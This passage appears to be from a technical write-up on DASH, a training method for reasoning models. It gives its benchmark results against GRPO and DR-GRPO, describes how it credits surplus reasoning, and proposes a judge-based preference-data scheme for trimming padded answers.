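DASH raised average accuracy by 0.5 points over GRPO and 1.3 over DR-GRPO, though it scored 2.8 points lower than DR-GRPO on AIME 2025. Its gain over GRPO was 1.5 points with an Olmo model and 4.1 with a Phi model. The brevity bonus left GRPO's average unchanged but lowered its AIME 2024 score by 3.3 points, so rewarding short answers in general can remove reasoning that the model needs.

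Better credit did not simply shorten the text with DASH either. Lee and colleagues describe its model as reasoning longer but more productively. It resolved about twice as many contradictions per correct attempt as GRPO's model did (0.92 against 0.47), and it abandoned approaches less often. DASH also does not penalise all surplus text. If a model reaches the right answer and then confirms it several times, each confirmation still earns positive credit, though less than the one before.

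Preference training lacks the information that lets DASH shorten answers. DASH can check several points within one attempt against a known answer, while DPO has only one label for each pair of answers. DASH also trains on the model's own attempts, so it can correct the surplus text the model produces.

A closer equivalent for open-ended answers would be to delete one paragraph and ask a judge whether the answer is worse without it. If it is not, the shorter version could be the chosen response and the original the rejected one. Since the two would differ only in the surplus paragraph, the label would directly penalize including it. The judge would still have to be free of length bias, or it would prefer the original even when the deleted paragraph was padding.
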